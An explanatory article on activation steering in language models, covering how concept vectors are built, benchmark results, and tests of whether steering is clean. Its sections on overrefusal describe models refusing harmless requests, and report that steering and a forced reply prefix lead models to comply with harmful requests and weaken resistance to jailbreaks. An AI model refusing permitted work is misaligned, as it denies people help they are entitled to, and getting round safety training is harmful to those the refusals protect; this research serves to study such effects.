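# When steering a language model toward a concept changes its hidden representations cleanly

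## How a steering intervention works

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes internally as it runs. The vector represents a concept, such as a cheerful tone or the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the method works, the output shows more of that concept. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a model: fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights, and prompting, which changes its input. Steering changes the model's intermediate computations while leaving its weights and input unchanged, so a user can switch it off at once. Some vectors affect the intended concept and little else, some have no visible effect, and some severely degrade the text.

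### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In a model with two billion parameters, the vector has roughly two thousand entries. One can picture it as a point in a space with that many dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. Adding two vectors means adding their corresponding entries.

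Most current language models are transformers, which pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention carries information between token positions, so the vector for "bank" can reflect a river mentioned earlier in the sentence. The MLP is a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately.

Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes an output and adds it on. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the result as a sum, leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

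h_ℓ = h_0 + (all attention outputs up to layer ℓ) + (all MLP outputs up to layer ℓ)

Here h_0 is the token's starting vector and h_ℓ is its vector after layer ℓ. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token after one layer is called an activation, or hidden representation. After the last layer, the model converts the total into probabilities for the next token.

This additive design makes steering easy to try. The researcher adds a steering vector to the sum as one more term, and the later layers take the total as input, with no label marking which part the researcher added.

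### Concepts as directions

Adding a vector can push a model toward a concept only if the concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts do correspond to such directions. Under this hypothesis, how far an activation extends along a concept's direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction makes the model behave as though the concept were more present.

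The linear representation hypothesis is an assumption, and its strong version is a poor one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish the strong version, that networks represent every feature as a linear direction, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week around a circle, and some represent the numbers in two-digit additions along a spiral. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that many human-interpretable features behave linearly over a useful range.

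The weak version has the opposite problem. Almost nothing could refute it, because a defender can reply that any concept found not to be linear was never among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to specify its model, layer, concept and data. OthelloGPT, a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, shows why the wording of the concept matters. It represents the board linearly, but in terms of the player to move. Simple linear classifiers applied to its activations distinguished "my disc" from "your disc" with 99 percent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers, but distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Testing only for black and white would have suggested that the model's representation of the board was not linear.

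In much of the steering literature, researchers justify linear methods by assuming the hypothesis is true. Ostermann and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that steering needs only approximate, local linearity. That seems right, but whether such linearity holds is then a separate empirical question for each concept, layer and model.

### Three ways to obtain a concept vector

Suppose a researcher has collected texts that show a concept and texts that do not, run the model on all of them, and stored the activations from one layer.

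The simplest recipe is the difference of means:

v = (average activation with the concept) − (average activation without it)

Accidental differences between texts tend to cancel in the averages. Systematic differences between the two sets remain, and these may include more than the concept. If the texts with the concept are also longer, part of v will represent length.

A second method is to train a linear probe, a classifier with one weight per entry of the activation. The probe multiplies each entry by its weight, sums the products, and converts the sum into a probability that the concept is present. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels, and the list of weights serves as the concept vector. This vector can point in a different direction from the difference of means. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates this with the concepts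 "cat" and "happy", whose representation vectors are not perpendicular. To detect "cat" without interference from "happy", the probe's vector must be perpendicular to the "happy" vector, which tilts it away from the "cat" vector.

The third recipe uses the first principal component, which is the direction along which the activations have the greatest variance. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. Finding this direction requires no labels, but it corresponds to the concept only if the concept is the main thing that makes the activations differ.

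### Adding the vector

With a vector in hand, the intervention is one line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the concept vector, α is a number that scales v, and h' is the steered activation passed to the next layer.

To apply the formula, researchers must choose a layer, a set of token positions and a strength α. They most often choose a middle layer. Many methods add the vector at every token of the prompt and the response, but Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, obtained strong results by intervening at only four prompt tokens, two at the start and two at the end. The strength must be high enough to have an effect but low enough not to damage the text. Because concept vectors differ in length, the length of αv as a fraction of the length of h is a more informative measure of strength than α alone.

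Using the same α at every token is convenient, but it doesn't match how prompts affect a model. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) measured how an instruction in the prompt shifts a model's activations and found large shifts at some tokens and almost none at others.

A toy model with two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. Take four texts:

| Text | Activation | Score along v |
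|---|---|---|
| With the concept | (4, 7) | 8.0 |
| With the concept | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| Without the concept | (1, 3) | 3.0 |
| Without the concept | (3, 1) | 2.6 |

The average activation is (5, 6) with the concept and (2, 2) without it, so their difference v is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing v by its length gives (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score is the sum of its entries multiplied by the matching entries of this vector, so the activation (1, 3) has a score of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.0.

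Now steer that activation with α = 0.5:

h' = (1, 3) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (2.5, 5)

The score along v rises from 3.0 to 5.5, half the distance between the two averages. At right angles to v, along (−0.8, 0.6), the activation measures 1.0 both before and after the change. The method is appealing because, in theory, it moves the concept and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. But the added vector is not small. Its length is 2.5, compared with 3.2 for the original activation, so the strength is about 79 percent.

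The other two recipes give different vectors on the same four points. A probe would find a direction close to (1, 1), since the two entries sum to 11 in both texts with the concept and to 4 in both texts without it. The first principal component of the two texts with the concept runs along (1, −1), almost at right angles to v, so it captures how those two texts differ from each other and almost nothing about the concept. The first principal component of all four points is within four degrees of v, because the concept is the largest source of variation in this example.

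Real activations are much less regular than those in the toy case. There, each text without the concept has a partner whose activation differs from its own by exactly (3, 4), and there are no further dimensions that could represent anything else.

### AxBench and the vectors that came after it

Until 2025, researchers mostly tested steering methods on a few concepts each, with tests of their own design. The benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared about a dozen methods on the same material. It used two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into many candidate features without human labelling. Each method had 144 training texts per concept, half with the concept and half without.

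The benchmark has two tasks, detection and steering. Detection measures how well a method's scores separate new passages that contain the concept from passages that don't. The result is the probability that a random passage with the concept scores higher than a random passage without it, so guessing would give 0.5. In the steering task, the model answers ordinary instructions while the intervention runs, and another language model gives each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score combines the three grades so that a failure on any one lowers the total. For each concept, each vector method could be tested at 14 strengths on five instructions and was then scored on five others.

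| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

These scores are averages over the four layers. Difference of means was among the best methods for detecting a concept, but it scored only about a quarter as high as prompting at producing one. The probe matched difference of means at detection but steered less than half as well as it did. The high detection scores should be discounted somewhat, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so most of the concepts could be detected from vocabulary alone. Wu and colleagues also note that the concept labels tend to refer to particular words and miss broader abstractions.

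Later work tried to raise steering scores by training the vector specifically for steering. Training runs the model with the vector in place and adjusts the vector to make responses that show the concept more probable. AxBench had included a basic version of this method, which came last, scoring 0.072 at layer 10 of the 2B model. Bao and colleagues attribute the low score to training at a fixed strength of one. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, varied the strength during training and reached 0.663 at that layer. When they also trained on pairs of responses, teaching the steered model to favour the one with the concept, the score rose to 0.756, above prompting's 0.698. Prompting still scored higher at the other layers they tested and on larger models, with 1.547 against 1.269 on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3.

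Later results are close and depend on the model. Bao and colleagues trained the strength together with the direction. Their four-token vectors scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.803 against 0.698) and on Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-32B (1.102 against 1.060), but lower on Gemma-2-9B (0.905 against 1.075). Heyman and Vandeputte trained interventions to reproduce the shifts that a prompt causes, with a separate strength for each token. When applied at every layer, these scored higher than prompting on Gemma-2-2B (0.871 against 0.731) and Gemma-2-9B (1.120 against 1.075), although the 2B model's answers were less relevant to the question. Their single-layer versions scored lower than prompting.

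Two more papers use the same benchmark. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that a trained shift steers Gemma-2-2B nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small trainable correction to the weights. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) disputes the low ranking of sparse autoencoders and argues that they can outperform simple baselines. It chose the steering strength separately for each feature, from twenty values.

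At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, steering with a difference-of-means vector scores 0.297. In the experiments of Bao and colleagues, a trained vector added to the same layer by the same formula, at every token, scores 0.769. Adding a vector at one layer can therefore achieve much more than difference of means does, and a large part of the gap must come from which vector is added and how strongly.

All of these scores are averages over many concepts, so a mean of 0.3 could come from five hundred mediocre results, or from a hundred good ones and many near zero. People who steer one behaviour at a time have seen uneven results. With the same model, recipe and care in collecting examples, one concept responds smoothly as α grows, another does not respond at any layer or strength, and a third moves in the wrong direction. What is different about the concepts that respond smoothly?

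## What counts as a clean change

Comparing concepts that respond well to steering with concepts that don't requires a definition of a good response. Researchers measure the response in both the model's hidden representations and its output. In the representations, they look at where the activation has moved. In the output, they look at the text the model writes or, in more controlled experiments, at the probabilities it gives to the next token.

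Steering always succeeds at the level of the representation at the layer where the vector is added. The arithmetic in the toy example holds for any vector in any model, but it doesn't limit how later layers respond.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, found a case where the two levels differ. They gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed the curve. They then took the difference between the mean activations for lists centred on 300 and lists centred on 700, all with a standard deviation of 100, and used it to push activations from the first group towards the second. When the centre of the predicted curve reached 500, halfway between the two, the curve had become much wider, though its width should have stayed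 the same.

A clean change therefore has to pass several tests. The target has to move by the intended amount, which researchers call efficacy. A stricter version, intervention faithfulness, compares the output with what the new value of the concept should produce. Other properties have to stay as they were, which is called specificity. The text also has to stay coherent, since otherwise a model that repeated "Golden Gate Bridge" endlessly would pass. Some researchers add naturalness, meaning that the altered activation should resemble one the model would produce by itself. In the number experiment, the change met the efficacy test because the centre of the curve moved as intended, but it failed on specificity because the width changed too.

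### Three kinds of specificity

No experiment can check every property that steering should leave unchanged, so whether a change counts as specific depends on which properties the researcher tests. Goyal and Daumé (2026) sort these properties into three groups in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. General specificity covers fluency and unrelated abilities, such as arithmetic. Control specificity covers behaviour closely related to the target that should stay the same. Robust specificity covers the same related behaviour on unusual inputs, including deliberate attacks.

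Goyal and Daumé's main case is overrefusal, in which models trained to refuse dangerous requests also refuse some harmless ones, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer the prop knife question while still refusing to explain how to make a bomb. They tried five methods on four models with two to eight billion parameters. One method, partial orthogonalisation, computes a direction for mistaken refusals, subtracts part of its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and removes the resulting direction from the activations.

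For Llama-3.1-8B, three of the methods gave these scores, where higher is better throughout:

| Test | Unsteered | Difference of means | Linear probe | Partial orthogonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmless requests (similar to training) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Answers harmless requests (harder, new source) | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| General knowledge | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
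| School mathematics | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

Without the last row, most people would call difference of means and partial orthogonalisation a success. For that row, Goyal and Daumé put 25 jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) in front of 100 harmful requests. The steered model's safety score was about half the unsteered model's. The score fell less on the other three models, by between 0.05 and 0.18, but every method lowered it on every model.

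The difference-of-means and probe vectors in the table already had some protection against this, because Goyal and Daumé had added harmful requests with proper refusals to the examples of desired behaviour. Leaving out these requests and refusals hardly changed the result. With difference of means, safety under jailbreaks fell by 0.28 either way.

Their explanation is that jailbreaks disguise harmful requests in the model's activations as well as in their wording. When they plotted activations from one layer along the two directions of greatest variance, jailbroken requests lay close to harmless ones. A vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then make it more willing to answer disguised ones too. This is plausible, but a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence. They also compared steered models only with unsteered ones, so some of the drop could come from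 disturbing the model in any direction.

A second case had the same outcome, though it involved no attackers. The aim was to make a model follow a passage in its prompt when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, one passage falsely states that the Duke Blue Devils won the 1994 college basketball championship, and the steered model should answer "Duke". Steering with difference of means raised the rate at which Qwen-2.5-7B gave the passage's answer from 55 to 80 percent. Without a passage, its accuracy fell only from 42 to 40 percent. But when the passage was on a related subject and irrelevant to the question, such as one about the 1996 championship, accuracy fell from 25 to 4 percent. The training examples contained no irrelevant passages, so they could not distinguish always answering from the passage from doing so only when it is relevant.

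Goyal and Daumé measured fluency with perplexity, which is low when a model predicts a text well. A model that answers everything with "I cannot answer" has very low perplexity, so they measured it on neutral requests, where a refusal would be out of place.

### Side effects across many methods

Specificity in this sense needs a target with a clear purpose. In AxBench, the aim is to work a given concept into the answer whether or not it suits the question, and answers were graded only on the concept, relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) tests the same kind of concept much more broadly. Its suite, SteerScope, has 15 metrics covering expression of the concept, fluency, language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following, resistance to jailbreaks, social bias, truthfulness, and how well each method works with new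 languages and with less training data. The paper tests 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma-2.

To compare methods, they plotted expression of the concept against the average of eleven kinds of damage, each rescaled to a common range. No steering method on either model expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without doing more damage. That includes the all-layer interventions of Heyman and Vandeputte, which had outperformed prompting on AxBench. On the 9B model, these interventions raised expression of the concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, with average damage of 0.12 across the other measures. For methods with an adjustable strength, damage generally grew with the effect. Trained vectors did better than vectors computed directly from activations, such as difference-of-means vectors.

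The average gives all eleven measures equal weight. Some steering methods beat prompting on particular abilities, so a user who cares about mathematics but not social bias could reasonably choose differently. Weak steering sometimes improved a measure it was not meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, the gain disappeared or became a loss, so it came from the vector's direction and not just from a small disturbance. Strictly speaking, an unintended improvement is also a failure of specificity, although it raises steering's score.

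The most useful test of cleanness changed the language of the prompts. Yang and colleagues trained each method on English and then tested it on Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, difference of means raised expression of the concept by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. But the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 points in English to 0.61 in the other languages, and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Prompting reduced relevance by 0.11 points in English and 0.20 in the other languages, and hardly reduced fluency in either case. Similarly, overrefusal steering still worked on harmless requests from a new source, but safety under jailbreaks collapsed. In both studies, the intended effect held up better on new inputs than the specificity did. Testing on inputs like the training examples will therefore tend to make steering look cleaner than it is.

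### Whether any prompt could produce the steered activation

Naturalness is a property of the activation itself. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) use the strictest possible definition, under which a steered activation is natural only if some prompt produces exactly that activation. They prove that, under certain assumptions, almost no steered activations meet this definition.

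The intuition is that prompts can produce only finitely many activations. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite, though enormous, and each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. Because the activation space is continuous, shifting an activation in some direction will almost certainly move it to a point that no prompt can produce.

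To make this precise, take two different prompts, s and s′, and write g for the squared distance between the steered activation of s and the ordinary activation of s′:

g(Θ, v) = ‖h(s′) − (h(s) + v)‖²

Here Θ stands for the model's weights. The two activations match only if g is zero. The function g is real-analytic, which means that around every point it equals a power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. In this case g is not zero everywhere, because an earlier theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues shows that with v = 0, two different prompts almost never give the same activation. So for weights and a vector drawn at random from continuous distributions, the probability of a match is zero. With finitely many pairs of prompts, the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

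Researchers compute real concept vectors from the same model, so these vectors are not random. A second theorem covers difference-of-means vectors, provided that each of the two sets contains at least two texts. If each set had only one text, the vector would be exactly the gap between two natural activations, and adding it to one would give the other. A third theorem covers a vector built to force a match at one token. The match almost surely fails at the next token.

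The proofs assume smooth functions inside the MLPs, randomly initialized weights trained for a finite number of steps, and arithmetic with unlimited precision. Actual models round their numbers, sometimes heavily, and the theorems do not cover that. However, Mishra and colleagues got the same experimental results with a model rounded to four bits as with the other models.

Those experiments used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeping the one that matches, then moving to the next position. On three models of about a billion parameters or fewer, it recovered the prompts from ordinary activations but found no match for even the first token when the activations were steered. Choosing the nearest token at each position instead mostly recovered the original prompt, which produced the unsteered answer.

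An exact match is too strict to be a useful test of steering quality. A steering vector a millionth as long as the activation fails this test just as a destructive one does, so the theorem cannot distinguish good steering from bad. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones, which is more important for judging an intervention.

### Straight and curved paths

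Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, measure naturalness as a matter of degree. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations of all questions with the same answer to get one point for each day. The seven points lie around a loop in the order of the days. A smooth curve through them approximates the region that natural activations occupy for this task. Mathematicians call such a smooth curve or surface a manifold.

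The model's answers also form a loop. When the right answer is Friday, the model assigns most of the probability to Friday and most of the rest to Thursday and Saturday. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to these output probabilities. Distances between days along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well, at 0.89 for weekdays and 0.36 in a similar task about people's ages.

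They then moved the activation from one day to another in fifty small steps, replacing the model's own activation with a point on the path each time. One path was a straight line:

h(t) = (1 − t) · h_start + t · h_end

Increasing t from 0 to 1 adds more and more of a difference-of-means vector to the starting average, which moves it in a straight line. The other path followed the curve, and the two can be far apart. If the days lay on a perfect circle of radius 1, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass about 0.22 from the centre, where there are no days.

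Along the curve, the model's answer changed in order from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, probability jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle of some paths, words unrelated to the task became more probable than any single answer of the correct type. The researchers added up the distance between the model's output and the nearest point on the natural output curve over the whole path. The total was 0.93 on the straight path and 0.34 on the curved one for weekdays, 1.09 and 0.36 for months, and 13.49 and 5.21 for ages. They also searched for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order, and the resulting paths followed the curve of activations more closely than straight lines did.

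Sarfati and colleagues got the same result in their number experiment, where moving along a curve through the natural activations shifted the centre but largely kept the width.

In the weekday experiment, the straight and curved paths start and end at the same two points, so the curve is better only in between. A straight line of the right length is enough to replace "Monday" with "Thursday". The curve matters for intermediate values, which are the goal of most steering, since users usually want a text to be somewhat more formal or somewhat less cautious. Whether formality or caution has such a curve is unknown. Wurgaft and colleagues knew the order of the days before they fitted anything, looked only at the next token, and left concepts such as refusal and sycophancy to later work.

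### Does an unnatural activation matter if the output is right?

A clean change does not matter in itself to a user who wants a certain kind of text. Steering that does exactly what the user wants still fails the exact-match test. Natural activations don't guarantee a good result either. A jailbreak is an ordinary prompt, so the activations it produces are natural by definition, but the model still writes what its developers trained it not to write.

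Whether a change is clean matters when researchers use steering as evidence about how a model normally works or what its users could make it do. Mishra and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3-8B trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. It complied with none of 572 harmful requests, even when the researchers forced its reply to begin with the word "Here". The same trick made the standard Llama-3-8B comply with 93 percent. Steering made the hardened model comply with 91 percent, which is far too high as an estimate of what people could get by typing, at least with this trick.

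Similar text can also come from quite different activations. With 32 or 64 examples of compliance in its prompt, Llama-3.2-1B began to answer harmful requests, much as it does under steering. But its activations were further from the steered ones than they were with no examples.

For practical control, distance from natural activations is probably best treated as a warning sign. In the weekday and number experiments, the outputs went wrong where the straight path left the region of natural activations. Such distance is a good reason to test an intervention more thoroughly, on more varied inputs, but not to reject one whose outputs have passed those tests.

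### Controls for a sound test

Even a measured change in the output can mislead. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited concept steering on 17 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They first steered the Qwen3 models using the same α and relative depth in each, and measured the probability of the concept's first token. The effect grew steadily from the smallest model to the 14B one, which made larger models appear easier to steer.

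With the same α, however, the added vector was between 12 and 27 percent as long as the activation, depending on the model, with no clear relation to model size. The remedy is to set the length of the push directly:

h' = h + c · ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the activation, v/‖v‖ is the concept vector scaled to length one, and c is the steering strength as a fraction. The trend disappeared when Wu, Zhao and Chen corrected the units. It also disappeared when they corrected only the measure of success, or only the way they chose the layer and strength.

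A researcher who tries many layers and strengths and reports the best result will partly be reporting luck, so the audit used some concepts to choose the layer and strength and scored the others. Across five Qwen3 models, the share of concepts that passed ranged from 25 to 88 percent under a fixed, hand-picked setting, and from 71 to 100 percent when the setting was chosen on separate concepts.

A concept had to meet three conditions to pass. For example, the audit paired Paris with Tokyo. The Paris vector had to make words such as "Eiffel" and "French" more probable relative to words related to Tokyo. The Tokyo vector had to do the reverse, and vectors in random directions had to do neither.

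Random directions are the weakest of these controls. In a space of about two thousand dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so it may miss everything the model responds to. SteerScope includes a stricter control, which computes a difference of means after shuffling the labels that mark which texts contain the concept. The shuffled vector comes from the same activations but has no systematic link to the concept. Because the two averages are then nearly equal, the vector tends to be short and must be scaled up to the real vector's length for a fair comparison. A vector for another concept is a still stricter control, since the model does respond to it. If the Tokyo vector also made "Eiffel" more probable, the Paris vector's effect might have more to do with cities in general than with Paris.

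As a last control, Wu, Zhao and Chen calculated a confidence interval to see how much the result depended on the concepts they had picked. They drew many random samples from their list of 24 concepts, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result for each sample. The effect of steering rose by 0.31 with each doubling of model size, with a 95 percent interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The interval includes zero, so they found no trend, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

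A push scaled to the length of the activation can still affect some models more than others, and some concepts more than others within a single model. On Qwen3-8B, with all of these controls in place, the average effect on log-probability was 20.4 for objects, 14.6 for cities, and 7.5 for abstractions such as freedom and justice.

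## How much of the variance a concept carries

In the audit by Wu, Zhao and Chen, abstractions such as freedom responded to steering less than half as strongly as objects did. One possible reason is that some concepts change a model's activations much more than others do, relative to everything else that differs from text to text. The variance share measures this as the fraction of the activations' total variance that comes from differences in the concept.

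### Splitting the variance in two

Suppose half of the texts in a collection contain the concept and half don't. The total variance of their activations is the sum of the within-group variance and the between-group variance. The within-group variance is the average squared distance of the activations from their own group's mean. The between-group variance is the average squared distance of the two group means from the overall mean.

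If the group means lie a distance Δ apart, the overall mean is halfway between them. Each group mean is then Δ/2 away from it, so the between-group variance is Δ²/4. With W for the within-group variance, added up over all dimensions, this gives:

variance share = (Δ²/4) / (Δ²/4 + W)

In the toy model with four texts, the two group averages were 5 apart, so the between-group variance is 6.25. Every activation lies at a squared distance of 2 from its group's average, so the within-group variance W is 2. The concept's share of the total variance is 6.25/8.25, or 76 percent. A real concept's share is usually far smaller, because topic, grammar, length and much else also add variance across thousands of dimensions.

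The share also depends on the choice of texts. If a fraction p of them contain the concept, the between-group variance is p(1 − p)Δ², which is largest when p is one half. If the concept occurs in one text in a thousand, this variance is about 250 times smaller than in a balanced collection, even though the two averages are equally far apart. Steering researchers usually use balanced collections, so their figures are a poor guide to how much of the variance a concept accounts for in ordinary text.

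### Other figures called explained variance

Papers on steering report several percentages that sound like the variance share but measure something else.

One is the share along the concept's own direction, which the researcher computes after projecting every activation onto the line through the two group means. If σ is the standard deviation within each group along that line, and d′ = Δ/σ, the share is d′²/(d′² + 4). In the toy model it is 99 percent, because the scores within each group differ by only 0.4 while the means are 5 apart. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that behaviours with better separation along this line are easier to steer.

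*One Concept at a Time* (Sood, 2025) proposes collecting pairs of texts that differ as little as possible apart from the concept, and subtracting one activation from the other in each pair. The explained variance is the fraction of these difference vectors' total squared length that lies along their top few principal components. In the toy model, one component explains 100 percent because both pairs differ by exactly (3, 4). A high explained variance means that the concept changes the activation in the same way each time. The change could be tiny, so a concept can have an explained variance close to 100 percent but a negligible variance share.

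In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also studied difference vectors, but asked what makes them vary. For each of 20 concepts, they combined 5 pairs of contrasting instructions with 100 questions to get 500 difference vectors, and scaled each vector to length one. They then split the variance by source. Averaged over three models, 42 percent came from the question, 16 percent from the instruction pair, and 42 percent from particular combinations of the two. Concepts tended to be less steerable when the question's share was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.40 over 60 combinations of model and concept. This is the reverse of the usual pattern, in which a larger share of variance is a good sign.

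A researcher with vectors for many concepts may report how much the first few principal components explain of the variance among those vectors. That figure describes how much the concepts resemble one another, not the properties of any single concept.

### Why a small share makes the direction hard to find

In a model larger than the toy one, a concept can account for very little of the total variance. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, with a within-group variance of 1 in each, and the group means are a distance of 2 apart, then the between-group variance is 1 and the total within-group variance, W, is 4,096. The concept's share of the total is therefore 1/4,097, or about 0.02 percent.

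Along the concept's own direction, though, the within-group variance is only 1, so the concept carries 50 percent of the variance. Anyone who knew this direction could detect the concept fairly well, scoring about 0.92 on AxBench's detection measure, close to the 0.94 that difference of means achieved.

In practice a researcher has to estimate the direction from examples. The average of n activations has a variance of 1/n in each dimension, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2/n. With 100 texts in each group, that is 0.02, which is negligible in any single dimension. Over 4,096 dimensions, however, it adds up to about 82, so the sampling error in the estimated vector has a length of about 9. This is about 4.5 times the length of the true shift, which is 2.

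The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For the estimated and true vectors, it is 2/√(4 + 82), or about 0.22.

There are two ways to improve the estimate, as the following cases show:

| | Δ = 2, 100 texts per group | Δ = 20, 100 texts per group | Δ = 2, 10,000 texts per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total variance | 0.02% | 2.4% | 0.02% |
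| Share along the concept's direction | 50% | 99% | 50% |
| Cosine with the true vector | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Stray part relative to intended shift | 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Moving the groups ten times further apart and collecting a hundred times more texts improve the estimate equally. The general rule, with s for the variance share and n for the number of texts in each group, is:

stray part / intended shift = √((1 − s) / (2ns))

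The two are equally long when n is about 1/(2s). A concept with a share of 2.4 percent needs about 20 texts of each kind to reach that point, and one with a share of 0.02 percent needs about 2,000. AxBench supplied 72 of each, which would be enough for a share of about 0.7 percent.

A small variance share makes a concept's direction hard to estimate. Once the direction is known, the result of steering depends on how later layers respond to a push along it, which can't be inferred from the variance share. A small share therefore doesn't by itself make a concept unsteerable. The push can also be small. In this example, moving an activation from one group's level of the concept to the other's takes 2 units, while a typical activation lies 64 units from its group's mean.

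Adding the poorly estimated vector at full length still moves the activation about 2 units along the true direction, but it also moves it 9 units in directions unrelated to the concept. If the researcher instead scales every vector to the same length, as Wu, Zhao and Chen did, the activation moves along the true direction by only about 22 percent of that length. The model will then appear to hardly respond to the concept because the estimate is poor.

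Estimation error also distorts the share of variance. The estimated vector in the first case has a length of about 9.3 instead of 2, so putting that length into the formula gives a share of about 0.5 percent, roughly twenty times the true value. The share along the estimated direction is distorted even more. It would be about 96 percent on the 200 texts that produced the vector, but about 4 percent on new texts. A nearly useless direction can therefore look excellent when separation is measured on the same texts used to estimate it.

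The estimated direction in this case would give a detection score of only about 0.62 on new texts. Scores on AxBench are much higher, so most of its concepts probably had more favorable conditions than this one.

### What the example leaves out

Two of the simplifying assumptions are that the noise is equally large in every dimension and independent between dimensions. In real activations, a few directions vary far more than the rest. The rule above still roughly holds, because the typical length of the stray part depends only on W, but the stray part lies mostly along those few directions. That may make it more disruptive than a push spread evenly over thousands of dimensions, since random pushes of similar length tend to do little.

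Unequal noise also changes which direction separates the groups best. Statisticians usually find this direction with Fisher's discriminant, which maximises between-group variance relative to within-group variance. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) notes that the difference of means gives the same direction when the within-group scatter is equal in all directions. When the scatter is unequal, Fisher's discriminant gives more weight to dimensions with little variance, and *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) warns that probes trained without a penalty on large weights favour directions that are poor guides to intervention.

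The example treats every text as a separate random draw, which overstates the error for many steering datasets. Researchers often use pairs of texts in which the question or the wording is the same and only the concept differs. Subtracting one activation from the other removes most of what the pair has in common. The error then depends on how much the differences vary from pair to pair, so a hundred good pairs may be enough to estimate a direction when a hundred unrelated texts would not be.

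Some pairs also produce much longer difference vectors than others, and these dominate a plain average. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, treat the directions of the differences as random draws scattered around the concept's true direction. Under this assumption, the best estimate of the true direction comes from scaling every difference to length one before adding them. Robertson and colleagues tried this scaling on Gemma-3-27B. It improved steering for 12 of 20 concepts and lowered the score of no other concept by more than one point out of 100. The largest gain, 6.5 points, was for references to the Golden Gate Bridge, where a few differences were about ten times as long as the rest. The lengths varied less on their other two models, and they kept the plain average as the default.

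More data doesn't remove systematic differences between the two sets of texts, such as length. In the example with Δ = 2, if a difference in length shifts the activations by 3 units at right angles to the concept, the estimated vector's cosine with the true vector can't exceed 2/√(4 + 9), or about 0.55, however many texts are used.

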